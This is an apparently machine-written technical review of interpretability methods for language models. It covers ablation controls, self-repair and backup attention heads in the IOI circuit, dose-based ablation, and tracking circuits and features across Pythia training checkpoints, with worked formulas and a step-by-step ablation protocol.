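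A better control matches the type of component as well as the number. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the control for each circuit is a random set from outside it, with the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. The necessity of the circuit is

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For example, if the intact model scores 80%, the model without the control set scores 60%, and the model without the circuit scores 20%, necessity is 0.5.

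Most of the circuits passed this test, but ablating a task's own circuit cut accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. With a second method of finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many components, mostly MLP blocks, that nearly every task seems to need. Circuits built from individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points. Another task's circuit is a much stricter control than a random set. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a similarly strict control for induction heads, comparing its selected heads with the model's next induction heads.

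Random controls also need many draws. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), the effect of removing six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early layers. An average over a few draws can depend mostly on whether one of them included such layers.

The control tasks, on which performance should stay intact, also need to be matched to the target task. A good control task has the same answer format as the target and is about as fragile, and the researcher should correct both scores for chance. If the control task is much more robust than the target, intact performance on it is only weak evidence for the explanation.

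### Removing a model's ability to write code

Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, matched their control at the level of individual weights. They ranked the weights of three models by importance for code and for general text, then selected a region of weights in the top 0.5% for code but not for general text. In Llama-3.1-8B this region contained about 24 million weights, or roughly 0.3% of the model. The control set did not overlap with the region, but had the same number of weights in each part of the network and a similar distribution of weight sizes.

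Setting the region's weights to zero eliminated code generation in all three models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 62.8% to 0%, but still scored 59.8% when the control weights were zeroed instead. The damage extended beyond code. Accuracy on maths word problems fell from 81.5% to 18.0%, compared with 74.5% for the control.

The control rules out the number and size of the weights as the cause, but removing the control weights did less overall harm. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.3 to 15.3 without the region and only to 9.4 without the control weights. Perhaps code generation is fragile, and removing the control weights did too little damage to break it.

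Other results in the study make this unlikely. Kum and colleagues also pruned the smallest 30% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, without regard to code. This raised perplexity to 14.4, nearly as high as removing the region did, but the pruned model still scored 53.0% on HumanEval. So removing the region harms code much more than the rise in perplexity would suggest.

Kum and colleagues then tested whether the same weights still mattered in optimised versions of the models. They made 21 comparisons, covering three methods of lowering precision, three methods of pruning, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. Removing the original region cut code generation to zero or nearly zero in almost every case, while models without the control weights kept at least 61% of their score. Yet when they searched for the region again in each optimised model, they typically recovered only about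 60% of the original weights. Failing to find the same weights in a related model is therefore weak evidence that they no longer matter.

These were single runs, each with a single control set, so the study can't show how much the controls would vary. It also locates a capability without explaining how the weights produce it. A mechanistic explanation would have to predict something more specific, such as which kinds of programming errors appear first.

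### Selective removal by training

*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) trains a small weight edit to remove one capability and spare the rest. The training pushes the model to give the right and wrong answers equal probability, and penalises any effect of the edit on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues compared this method with eight others that first identify important components and then add noise to them.

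The contrast was greatest on IOI with Llama-3.2-1B. SCALPEL cut accuracy by 43 percentage points, while perplexity rose only from 11.1 to 11.2 and the average score on 24 varied tasks fell from 0.50 to 0.49. Causal tracing, the most effective of the other methods, cut IOI accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the average score to 0.04. A model that damaged would probably fail at IOI whether or not causal tracing had found the right components. SCALPEL's result shows that a model can lose much of its IOI ability without such general damage. In another test on six models, SCALPEL cut accuracy on common-sense reasoning by 10 to 38 points, and the average score on other tasks never fell by more than 0.03.

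The comparison favours SCALPEL because it was the only method that trained its edit to avoid side effects. That training also limits what the result shows about mechanism. An edit could make the two answers equally likely by suppressing the correct one in the last few layers, while leaving the components that compute it intact. To test for this, Fu and colleagues would need to check whether heads such as the name movers still behave normally in the edited model.

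## Removing components and accounting for compensation

A correct explanation can fail an ablation test because of the value that replaces the component's output, or because other components compensate for the loss.

### What to put in the component's place

A head's output on any input is its average output over a set of reference inputs plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, notes that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the model needs any output from the head, and mean ablation tests whether it needs the information that changes from input to input. If a name mover always signals that a name comes next and also signals which name, mean ablation removes only the information about which name.

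Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input. That output is realistic for the head, but it carries information from the other input, so an ablated name mover may promote a name that appeared there, such as "Alice". Optimal ablation instead uses a constant output, chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimize the model's loss on the task.

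| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Does the model need any output from this component? | Later components may never have received such a value in training |
| Mean | Average over reference inputs | Does it need the information that varies between those inputs? | The average keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common |
| Resample | Output on another input | Does it need the information from this input? | The other input adds misleading information |
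| Optimal | The least harmful constant | How well can the model do with a fixed output here? | The constant may do part of the component's job |

The reference inputs matter as much as the type of ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the signal that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. They also averaged separately within each sentence template so that the replacement kept the right grammatical information for its position.

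The choice of ablation method can change a conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits extracted using common or rare tokens work better on tokens of the same frequency. Under resample ablation they did, by a small but statistically significant margin in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. Zero ablation was a poor test here because it set 71% to 95% of the model's connections to zero at once. This moved activations so far from their normal range that accuracy fell below 0.4% in every model with at least 410 million parameters. But the disagreement between resample and mean ablation is enough to cast doubt on whether the circuits were specialised by token frequency.

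All these methods change a component's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching changes it for only some of them. To test whether head A affects head B directly, the researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but send B the output that A had on the altered sentence. This change can reach B through the residual stream and MLP layers but not through other attention heads, which keep their original outputs.
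3. Let everything after B run normally, and measure the change in the answer.

Wang and colleagues first used path patching from each head to the logits. Patching any of three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, lowered the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Patching 10.7 or 11.10, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference. The other heads kept their original outputs and so couldn't compensate, which is why path patching showed that the name movers were important even though ablating them barely affects the answer.

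### Removing the name movers

*Conditional Co-Ablation* gives the clearest figures for this effect. The intact model's logit difference is 2.57 on the paper's prompts, lower than the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on theirs. The table shows how far zero ablation reduces the 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Effects of single heads, added up | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
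| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group of heads alone did little damage. Ablating both did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the joint effect was about equal to the sum. A researcher who ablated these heads one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much.

In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52 directly to the logit difference, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. With the name movers ablated, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The backups' contribution therefore rose by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so about half the compensation came from heads outside the documented backup group. These include the negative name movers, which probably had less to suppress once the name movers were ablated. Even with all eleven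 name movers and backups ablated, the model kept half of its original logit difference, so a complete account of IOI has to include more than these two groups.

### From the Hydra effect to single heads

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model on a different task. They ablated whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays. They used resample ablation with 15 alternative prompts because results from a single replacement varied a lot.

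They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the answer when nothing else changes. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because an ablation can also break later layers that depend on the missing output.

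When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation and nearly all of the response came from MLP layers.

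Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates for removed components, and it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They defined

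self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in late layers across several model families and sizes, but it was incomplete and hard to predict. When the same head was ablated, self-repair might restore very little of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

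Some of the repair came from LayerNorm rather than from other heads or neurons. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer computes the logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The measure of size fell on 100% of these tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

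Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For the head they studied most closely, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

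Model size matters too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated retrieval heads, which do the same job as name movers, in six Pythia models. They split the result of each ablation exactly:

drop in logit difference = direct contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

Release is how much less copy-suppression heads, such as the negative name movers, suppress the answer after the ablation. Backup is the net increase in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation is the effect of LayerNorm. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating ten retrieval heads produced 0.97 of repair, of which 0.32 was release and 0.51 was backup.

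To compare models fairly, Gupta and colleagues measured how much each restored after losing 0.5 of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, so it did slightly better than before the ablation, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. The smaller model had more suppression to release (25% of its normal logit difference, compared with 5% in the larger one), and its other heads also compensated more. Models from the OPT family showed the same trend.

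A researcher who ablates name movers in a small model and a large one may therefore see almost no effect in the small model and a clear drop in the large one, even if the heads do the same job in both. The researcher has to match the direct contribution removed, rather than the number of heads ablated, and allow for less repair in the larger model when predicting the effect.

### Finding components that matter only after an ablation

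Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the name movers and looking for heads whose direct effect had grown. *Conditional Co-Ablation* turns this into a general procedure, abbreviated CoAx, which doesn't need to know the right answer. It takes a primary set, here the three name movers, and works as follows:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change.
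3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn and record the change from the logits in step 3.
5. Rank the heads by how much larger their effect is in step 4 than in step 2.

The score for a head is

score = V(effect with the primary set ablated) − V(effect in the intact model)

where V is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions, and V correctly ignores it. The subtraction matters because some heads are important whether or not the name movers are present.

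A simple example shows why the intact model may not be enough. Suppose the strength of the signal for the right answer is

signal = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the primary set is working and 0 if it is gone, and b is 1 if the backup is present and 0 if it is ablated. When q = 1, the signal is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup does nothing, and methods that estimate importance from gradients also give it zero. When q = 0 the signal equals b, so ablating the backup destroys it. An irrelevant head would look exactly like the backup in the intact model, so no score based on one head at a time can tell them apart there.

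In a test on the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small, CoAx had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best importance score computed on the intact model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Using only the effects from step 4, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. CoAx scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean and resample ablation and with random replacement values, so the type of ablation made little difference.

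They also checked that CoAx was not just finding heads that respond to any damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC for the documented backups fell to about 0.40. When they fixed LayerNorm at its original values, the score with the real name movers rose to 0.983, so LayerNorm's rescaling did not produce the result.

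The ranking works less well in practice than an AUC of 0.941 may suggest. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, and about six of the top 20. A researcher who knows what a backup should look like can also find candidates in the intact model. With no ablation, ranking heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96.

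To test whether the backups cause the recovery, the researchers ablated the name movers and froze the documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight CoAx heads lowered it by 0.90. But freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient score, none of them a documented backup, lowered it by 1.36, so a large drop from freezing doesn't show that the frozen heads are backups.

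Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small, the CoAx score had an average rank correlation of 0.123 with how much each head contributed to the repair. In eight other models, the primary set was four induction heads. In all eight, ablating these four along with the ten heads CoAx ranked highest did more damage than ablating them along with ten random heads. In three of the eight, however, choosing the ten by their separate effects in the intact model did more damage than using CoAx's ranking. GPT-2 small is the only one of these models with documented backups, so it is unknown how many of the heads found in the others are backups.

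### Treating an ablation as a dose

A full ablation shows how a network behaves with and without a component, but not how it behaves when the component is partly removed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the strength of the intervention. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

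For each pair, they placed the core neuron's activation on a scale called the dose, λ. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation on the statement, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron gives no information about which statement is true. If m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the normal one, then replacing the activation with any value v gives a dose of

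λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. On the true statement, replacing the activation with 4 gives a dose of 0, as a researcher would want. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which is well past the value for the opposite statement, so it reverses and exaggerates the neuron's signal instead of removing it.

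Mean ablation can also go wrong. If the average activation is 4 but the activations for some pair are 6 and 5, the dose for the true statement is 2 × (5.5 − 4) / (−1) = −3. In the data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Resample ablation from an even mix of true and false statements roughly amounts to choosing at random, with equal odds, between a dose of +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which reverses the signal.

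Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict at each dose. They gave the unit its activation from the opposite statement, computed with the core at the matching dose, and recorded how much support for the right verdict was lost. Between −1 and +1 the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E = own + gain × λ

where "own" is what the unit contributes when the core gives no information. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight: its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive gain is a relay, whose contribution falls along with the core's.

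One neuron in Gemma-2-9B had a gain of −0.73 and, on true statements, an own contribution of −0.33. In the intact model it contributed −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, which counted against the right verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributed only −0.33. Its contribution rose by 0.73 because removing the signal also removed the neuron's negative response to it, not because a backup switched on. An ordinary ablation study would record this rise as self-repair.

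Of 81 later units, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. The size of a unit's gain correlated with how well its input weights lined up with the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but the weights didn't predict whether the gain was positive or negative.

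The new doses lay between the old ones, so this test shows that the response is smooth but doesn't show that it is linear. A curve fitted to the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses considerably better than the line did. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, and the line no longer fits. All the units came from one task with one-word answers, and the researchers picked them because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. The ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different among other units.

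### Backup or counterweight?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and the study lists five of them as backup name movers. The strongest was the negative name mover 10.7, with a gain of −0.89, seven times the size of the next. On this view, the apparent backup is a response that was already active before the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by contrast, describes the backups as dormant until the name movers fail.

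A perfectly dormant backup and a counterweight both produce a straight line with a negative slope, so the line can't be used to tell them apart. In the formula for the dormant backup, the backup contributes 0.5 when the primary set works at half strength (q = 0.5) and 0.75 when q = 0.25. The two differ in the intact model, where the backup contributes nothing and the Gemma neuron opposes the answer.

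In the intact model, the documented backups make a positive direct contribution, 0.57 in total, so they are neither dormant nor opposing the answer. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating a backup rose gradually, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal increases suggest that the heads were sensitive to the name movers all along, as Ahmad and colleagues argue. However, the average could look just as smooth if each head switched on at a different point, or at different points on different prompts.

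Head 10.6 is a possible exception. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed all three name movers and found that the head's direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues changed two name movers, measured the head's total effect, and found a gain of −0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero. They acknowledge that a component would contradict their account if it had almost no coupling to the core in the intact model and became active only under ablation. Head 10.6 may be such a component, but the two experiments aren't comparable because they used different interventions and measured different effects.

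A single experiment could settle this by varying the strength of all three name movers in small steps, from slightly above normal down to zero, and measuring each later head separately on each prompt. Strengthening the name movers matters because it tests the response without damaging anything, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't try it. The table gives the possible results for a head.

| Contribution in the intact model | As the name movers weaken | As they grow slightly stronger | Interpretation |
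|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Rises steadily | Becomes more negative | Counterweight |
| About zero | No change at first, then a rise | No change | Backup recruited by damage |
| Positive | Rises steadily | Falls | Backup that is always partly active |

Both kinds of compensation probably exist, since the negative name mover 10.7 behaves like a counterweight and the documented backups behave more like the last row. If a head responds steadily as the name movers are weakened, a researcher can weaken them slightly, measure the response, and include the expected compensation in the prediction for the full ablation. Slight weakening doesn't reveal a backup that becomes active only when the name movers are badly damaged, so the researcher has to search for it after the ablation.

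### A protocol for ablation tests

The following procedure allows for compensation. It assumes that the researcher has already chosen control tasks and matched sets of other components to ablate.

1. **Predict two numbers.** Write down the component's direct contribution and the expected drop in performance after compensation. Name any components that should compensate, and set the threshold below which a drop counts as negligible.
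2. **Choose reference inputs that lack only the relevant information.** For IOI, these are sentences with the same grammar and three different names. Use mean ablation and resample ablation, with many draws for the second. If they disagree about whether the component matters, report the result as unresolved.
3. **Check how strong the intervention is.** Where inputs come in opposite pairs, calculate the dose for each pair and report how many fall outside the range from −1 to +1. Include some partial doses.
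4. **Ablate the component and measure the repair.** Record the drop in performance and the direct contribution removed. The difference between them is self-repair.
5. **Repeat with LayerNorm fixed at its original values.** Any repair that disappears was only rescaling.
6. **Separate the rest.** Measure how much came from components that normally suppress the answer and how much from components that now support it more.
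7. **Search for backups on half of the prompts.** Rank the other components by how much their effects grow after the ablation. On the other half, ablate the top candidates together with the original component, and compare the damage with the sum of the separate effects and with matched random sets.
8. **Freeze the compensating components.** Ablate the original component again while holding them at their outputs from the intact model. Do the same with matched random components.
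9. **Apply the threshold from step 1 to the result of step 8.** Reject the claim that the component is necessary only if the drop is still negligible and the direct contribution was small to begin with.

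## Following a circuit through training and across model sizes

Early checkpoints and smaller models from the same family avoid the artificial damage of ablation, but the researcher no longer knows which components to examine. An attention head that copies names at the end of training may do something else at step 5,000.

The researcher therefore searches for the circuit anew in each model, scores its heads for the roles in the explanation, measures how strongly heads in one role affect heads in the next, and compares when the heads appear with when the ability appears. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this kind of test.

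### Models with public checkpoints

Tigges and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model trained on the same dataset for 300 billion tokens, at 2.1 million tokens per step. Each has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

Few other suites have such early checkpoints. Induction heads form somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training, and *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that the first checkpoint of OLMo, another open family, comes at about 4 billion. Even Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens).

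### Finding a circuit with EAP-IG

Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of each connection, or edge, all at once. Ablating the edges one by one in every checkpoint would take far too long.

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one that reverses the answer. For IOI, the corrupted prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answer becomes "John".
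2. Record the activation on each edge for both prompts.
3. Move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps. At each step, compute the gradient, which is how much the logit difference would change per unit of change in the activation.
4. Multiply the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

score = (activation on original − activation on corrupted) × average gradient

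Suppose an activation rises from 1 to 3 and the gradients at four steps are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The average gradient is 0.2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a score of 0.4. A method that used only the first gradient would score this edge zero.

Tigges and colleagues then kept the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried activations from the corrupted prompt. They did this on four tasks in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters: IOI, completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), matching a verb to its subject, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

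The search is noisy and can return different circuits for the same model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated it on the same model with resampled prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Across GPT-2 small, two Llama models and three tasks, the average overlap was only 0.56. An overlap of 0.56 between two checkpoints may therefore reflect no change in the model. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

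*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that different sentence templates activate different circuits for the same task, in both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small. A researcher should therefore use the same prompts at every checkpoint, and resample prompts within one checkpoint to see how much the circuit changes by chance.

### Scoring the heads and the links between them

A list of edges doesn't show what the heads do, so Tigges and colleagues scored each head in the circuit for several roles. For name movers, they reused Wang and colleagues' test of the head's copying weights. For induction heads, they repeated a random sequence and measured attention to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. For successor heads, which support the greater-than task, they checked whether the head's weights turn "Thursday" into "Friday" and "3" into "4".

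They also scored copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already appeared. In Pythia these heads help with IOI by suppressing the wrong name, whereas the similar negative name movers in GPT-2 small suppress the right one.

To measure the links, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the answer. At each stage they calculated

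share = effect of the heads with the expected role / effect of all heads that could act at that stage

The first share covers the direct effect of name movers and copy-suppression heads on the logits. The second covers the effect of S-inhibition heads on the name movers. The third covers the effect of induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads. If the model switched to another algorithm, heads without these roles would start to contribute, and at least one share should fall.

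### Do the heads appear when the ability does?

In the models that learned IOI, name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, during or just before the rise in performance. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and performance on the greater-than task rose immediately afterwards. Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that these heads are responsible for the abilities.

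The timing alone doesn't justify that much confidence. Only three of Pythia's 154 checkpoints fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so the order of events within that window is hard to establish. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed thousands of features through the training of two Pythia models and found that most began to form around step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens. A head with no connection to IOI could therefore easily appear at the same time as the ability. A fair baseline is the share of unrelated heads or features that match the timing just as well.

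The shared training data could also explain why the heads and abilities appear at the same time. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often the data require them. If so, the data may determine when many heads and abilities appear, whether or not one depends on the other.

The successor heads only partly fit the explanation. They emerged when expected, but their scores later declined while greater-than performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the function, each with a larger effect. Still, an advance prediction that performance would follow the heads' scores would have failed.

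A timing test at least needs a fixed rule for dating events. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, date an improvement by finding the pair of neighbouring checkpoints between which a score rises fastest per unit of log training time. The date is the midpoint on the log scale:

date = √(earlier step × later step)

Suppose the name-mover score is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and the logit difference is 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5 at the same steps. The heads' date is then step √(1,000 × 2,000), or about 1,414, and the ability's date is step √(2,000 × 3,000), or about 2,449. The ratio of the first date to the second is 0.58. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues treat ratios between 0.71 and 1.41 as ties, and 0.58 is below that range, so the heads came first.

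They used dates like these to test whether training acts on a concept before the model represents it clearly. For each of 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the concept from the model's activations. They measured how much of the training gradient pointed along the directions the probe used. If those directions make up 1% of the space but receive 4% of the squared gradient, the concentration is log₂(4) = 2. The "Concept Energy" is this concentration minus the same measure for a probe trained on random labels.

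Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. The comparison somewhat favours this result, because it compares the earliest of possibly several peaks with the single steepest rise. The result still matters for timing tests, because the internal changes behind an ability may begin well before any score for the finished component rises.

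Variation between training runs would give a stronger test. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 runs to the suite, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five sizes. If the explanation is right, runs in which name movers form unusually late should also learn IOI late. The test works only if the timing varies enough between seeds, but *PolyPythias* found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

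### Heads change while the algorithm persists

The most useful result in the Pythia study is that attention heads changed roles after the circuits had formed, while performance stayed steady. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took up the same role.

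The links also stayed steady. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer, and the other two shares were generally above 50%. Tigges and colleagues measured these shares at every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints in larger models up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found no large shift in any of the shares. An explanation based on roles would have made correct predictions for most of training, while one that named head 4.6 would have failed after 30 billion tokens.

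The shares may be high partly because Tigges and colleagues used a lenient rule for choosing heads. They chose the heads again at each checkpoint, and at the last stage a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to count, which let in more heads. Repeating the calculation with an equal number of randomly chosen heads would show how much of the 50% is due to the roles. This part of the study covered only IOI, so it can't show that algorithms for other tasks are equally stable.

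*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found the same pattern in a different circuit and in models outside the Pythia family. Xu looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its MLP parameters. All three could do induction early in training, but the set of heads that first showed the induction pattern and the set that showed it at the end overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.33. In OLMo, heads joined the circuit and none left, while in the other two models some of the strongest early heads dropped out.

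Xu also ablated the heads that had dropped out. In Pythia 1B, ablating three of them when the circuit first formed cut accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, the same ablation had no harmful effect. By then these heads attended mostly to the first token of the text and no longer contributed to induction.

In OLMoE, by contrast, head 6.1 lost the induction pattern completely, yet ablating it at the end of training still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, a large part of the final model's 4% to 5% accuracy on these artificial prompts. The head had become a duplicate-token head, and finding the earlier occurrence of a token is one of the steps in induction. Another head, 3.15, had never shown the induction pattern, but ablating it reduced accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

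A score for one role can therefore make a head seem to have left a circuit when it has only changed roles within it. To tell which happened, the researcher has to ablate the head at both checkpoints. Xu had only one training run of each model, and which heads change roles probably depends on the run.

### Following features with crosscoders

Researchers can also track features instead of heads. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would produce a different list of features for each, with no simple way to match features across checkpoints. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on several checkpoints. It encodes all their activations on the same text into one shared list of active features, then uses a separate decoder to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations from that list.

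Each decoder assigns a vector to every feature. If a checkpoint doesn't contain a feature, the training penalty pushes the length of that feature's vector towards zero, so the length shows how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this with linear probes and found that a feature's probe made more errors at checkpoints where its vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

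They trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using one middle layer of each for their main results. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token emerged between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the standard account, in which induction heads depend on previous-token heads. The timing is much harder to reconcile with the head scores, which show induction heads forming at around step 1,000. Perhaps the heads form first and more specialised features build on them later. Anyone predicting when a mechanism will emerge therefore has to specify whether they mean heads or features.

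Ge and colleagues also looked at subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns appeared first, and features for the phrase between subject and verb appeared later. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor to the right answer at different points in training. Ablating a few dozen features was enough to disrupt agreement, induction or IOI across the checkpoints, so the features causally affected performance.

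Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared three checkpoints at a time in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual model BLOOM 1B. They estimated how much ablating each feature would reduce the preference for the correct verb, then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all three to get the feature's relative indirect effect (RelIE). For example, effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 give scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. RelIE shows at which checkpoint a feature has the largest effect, but not how large that effect is.

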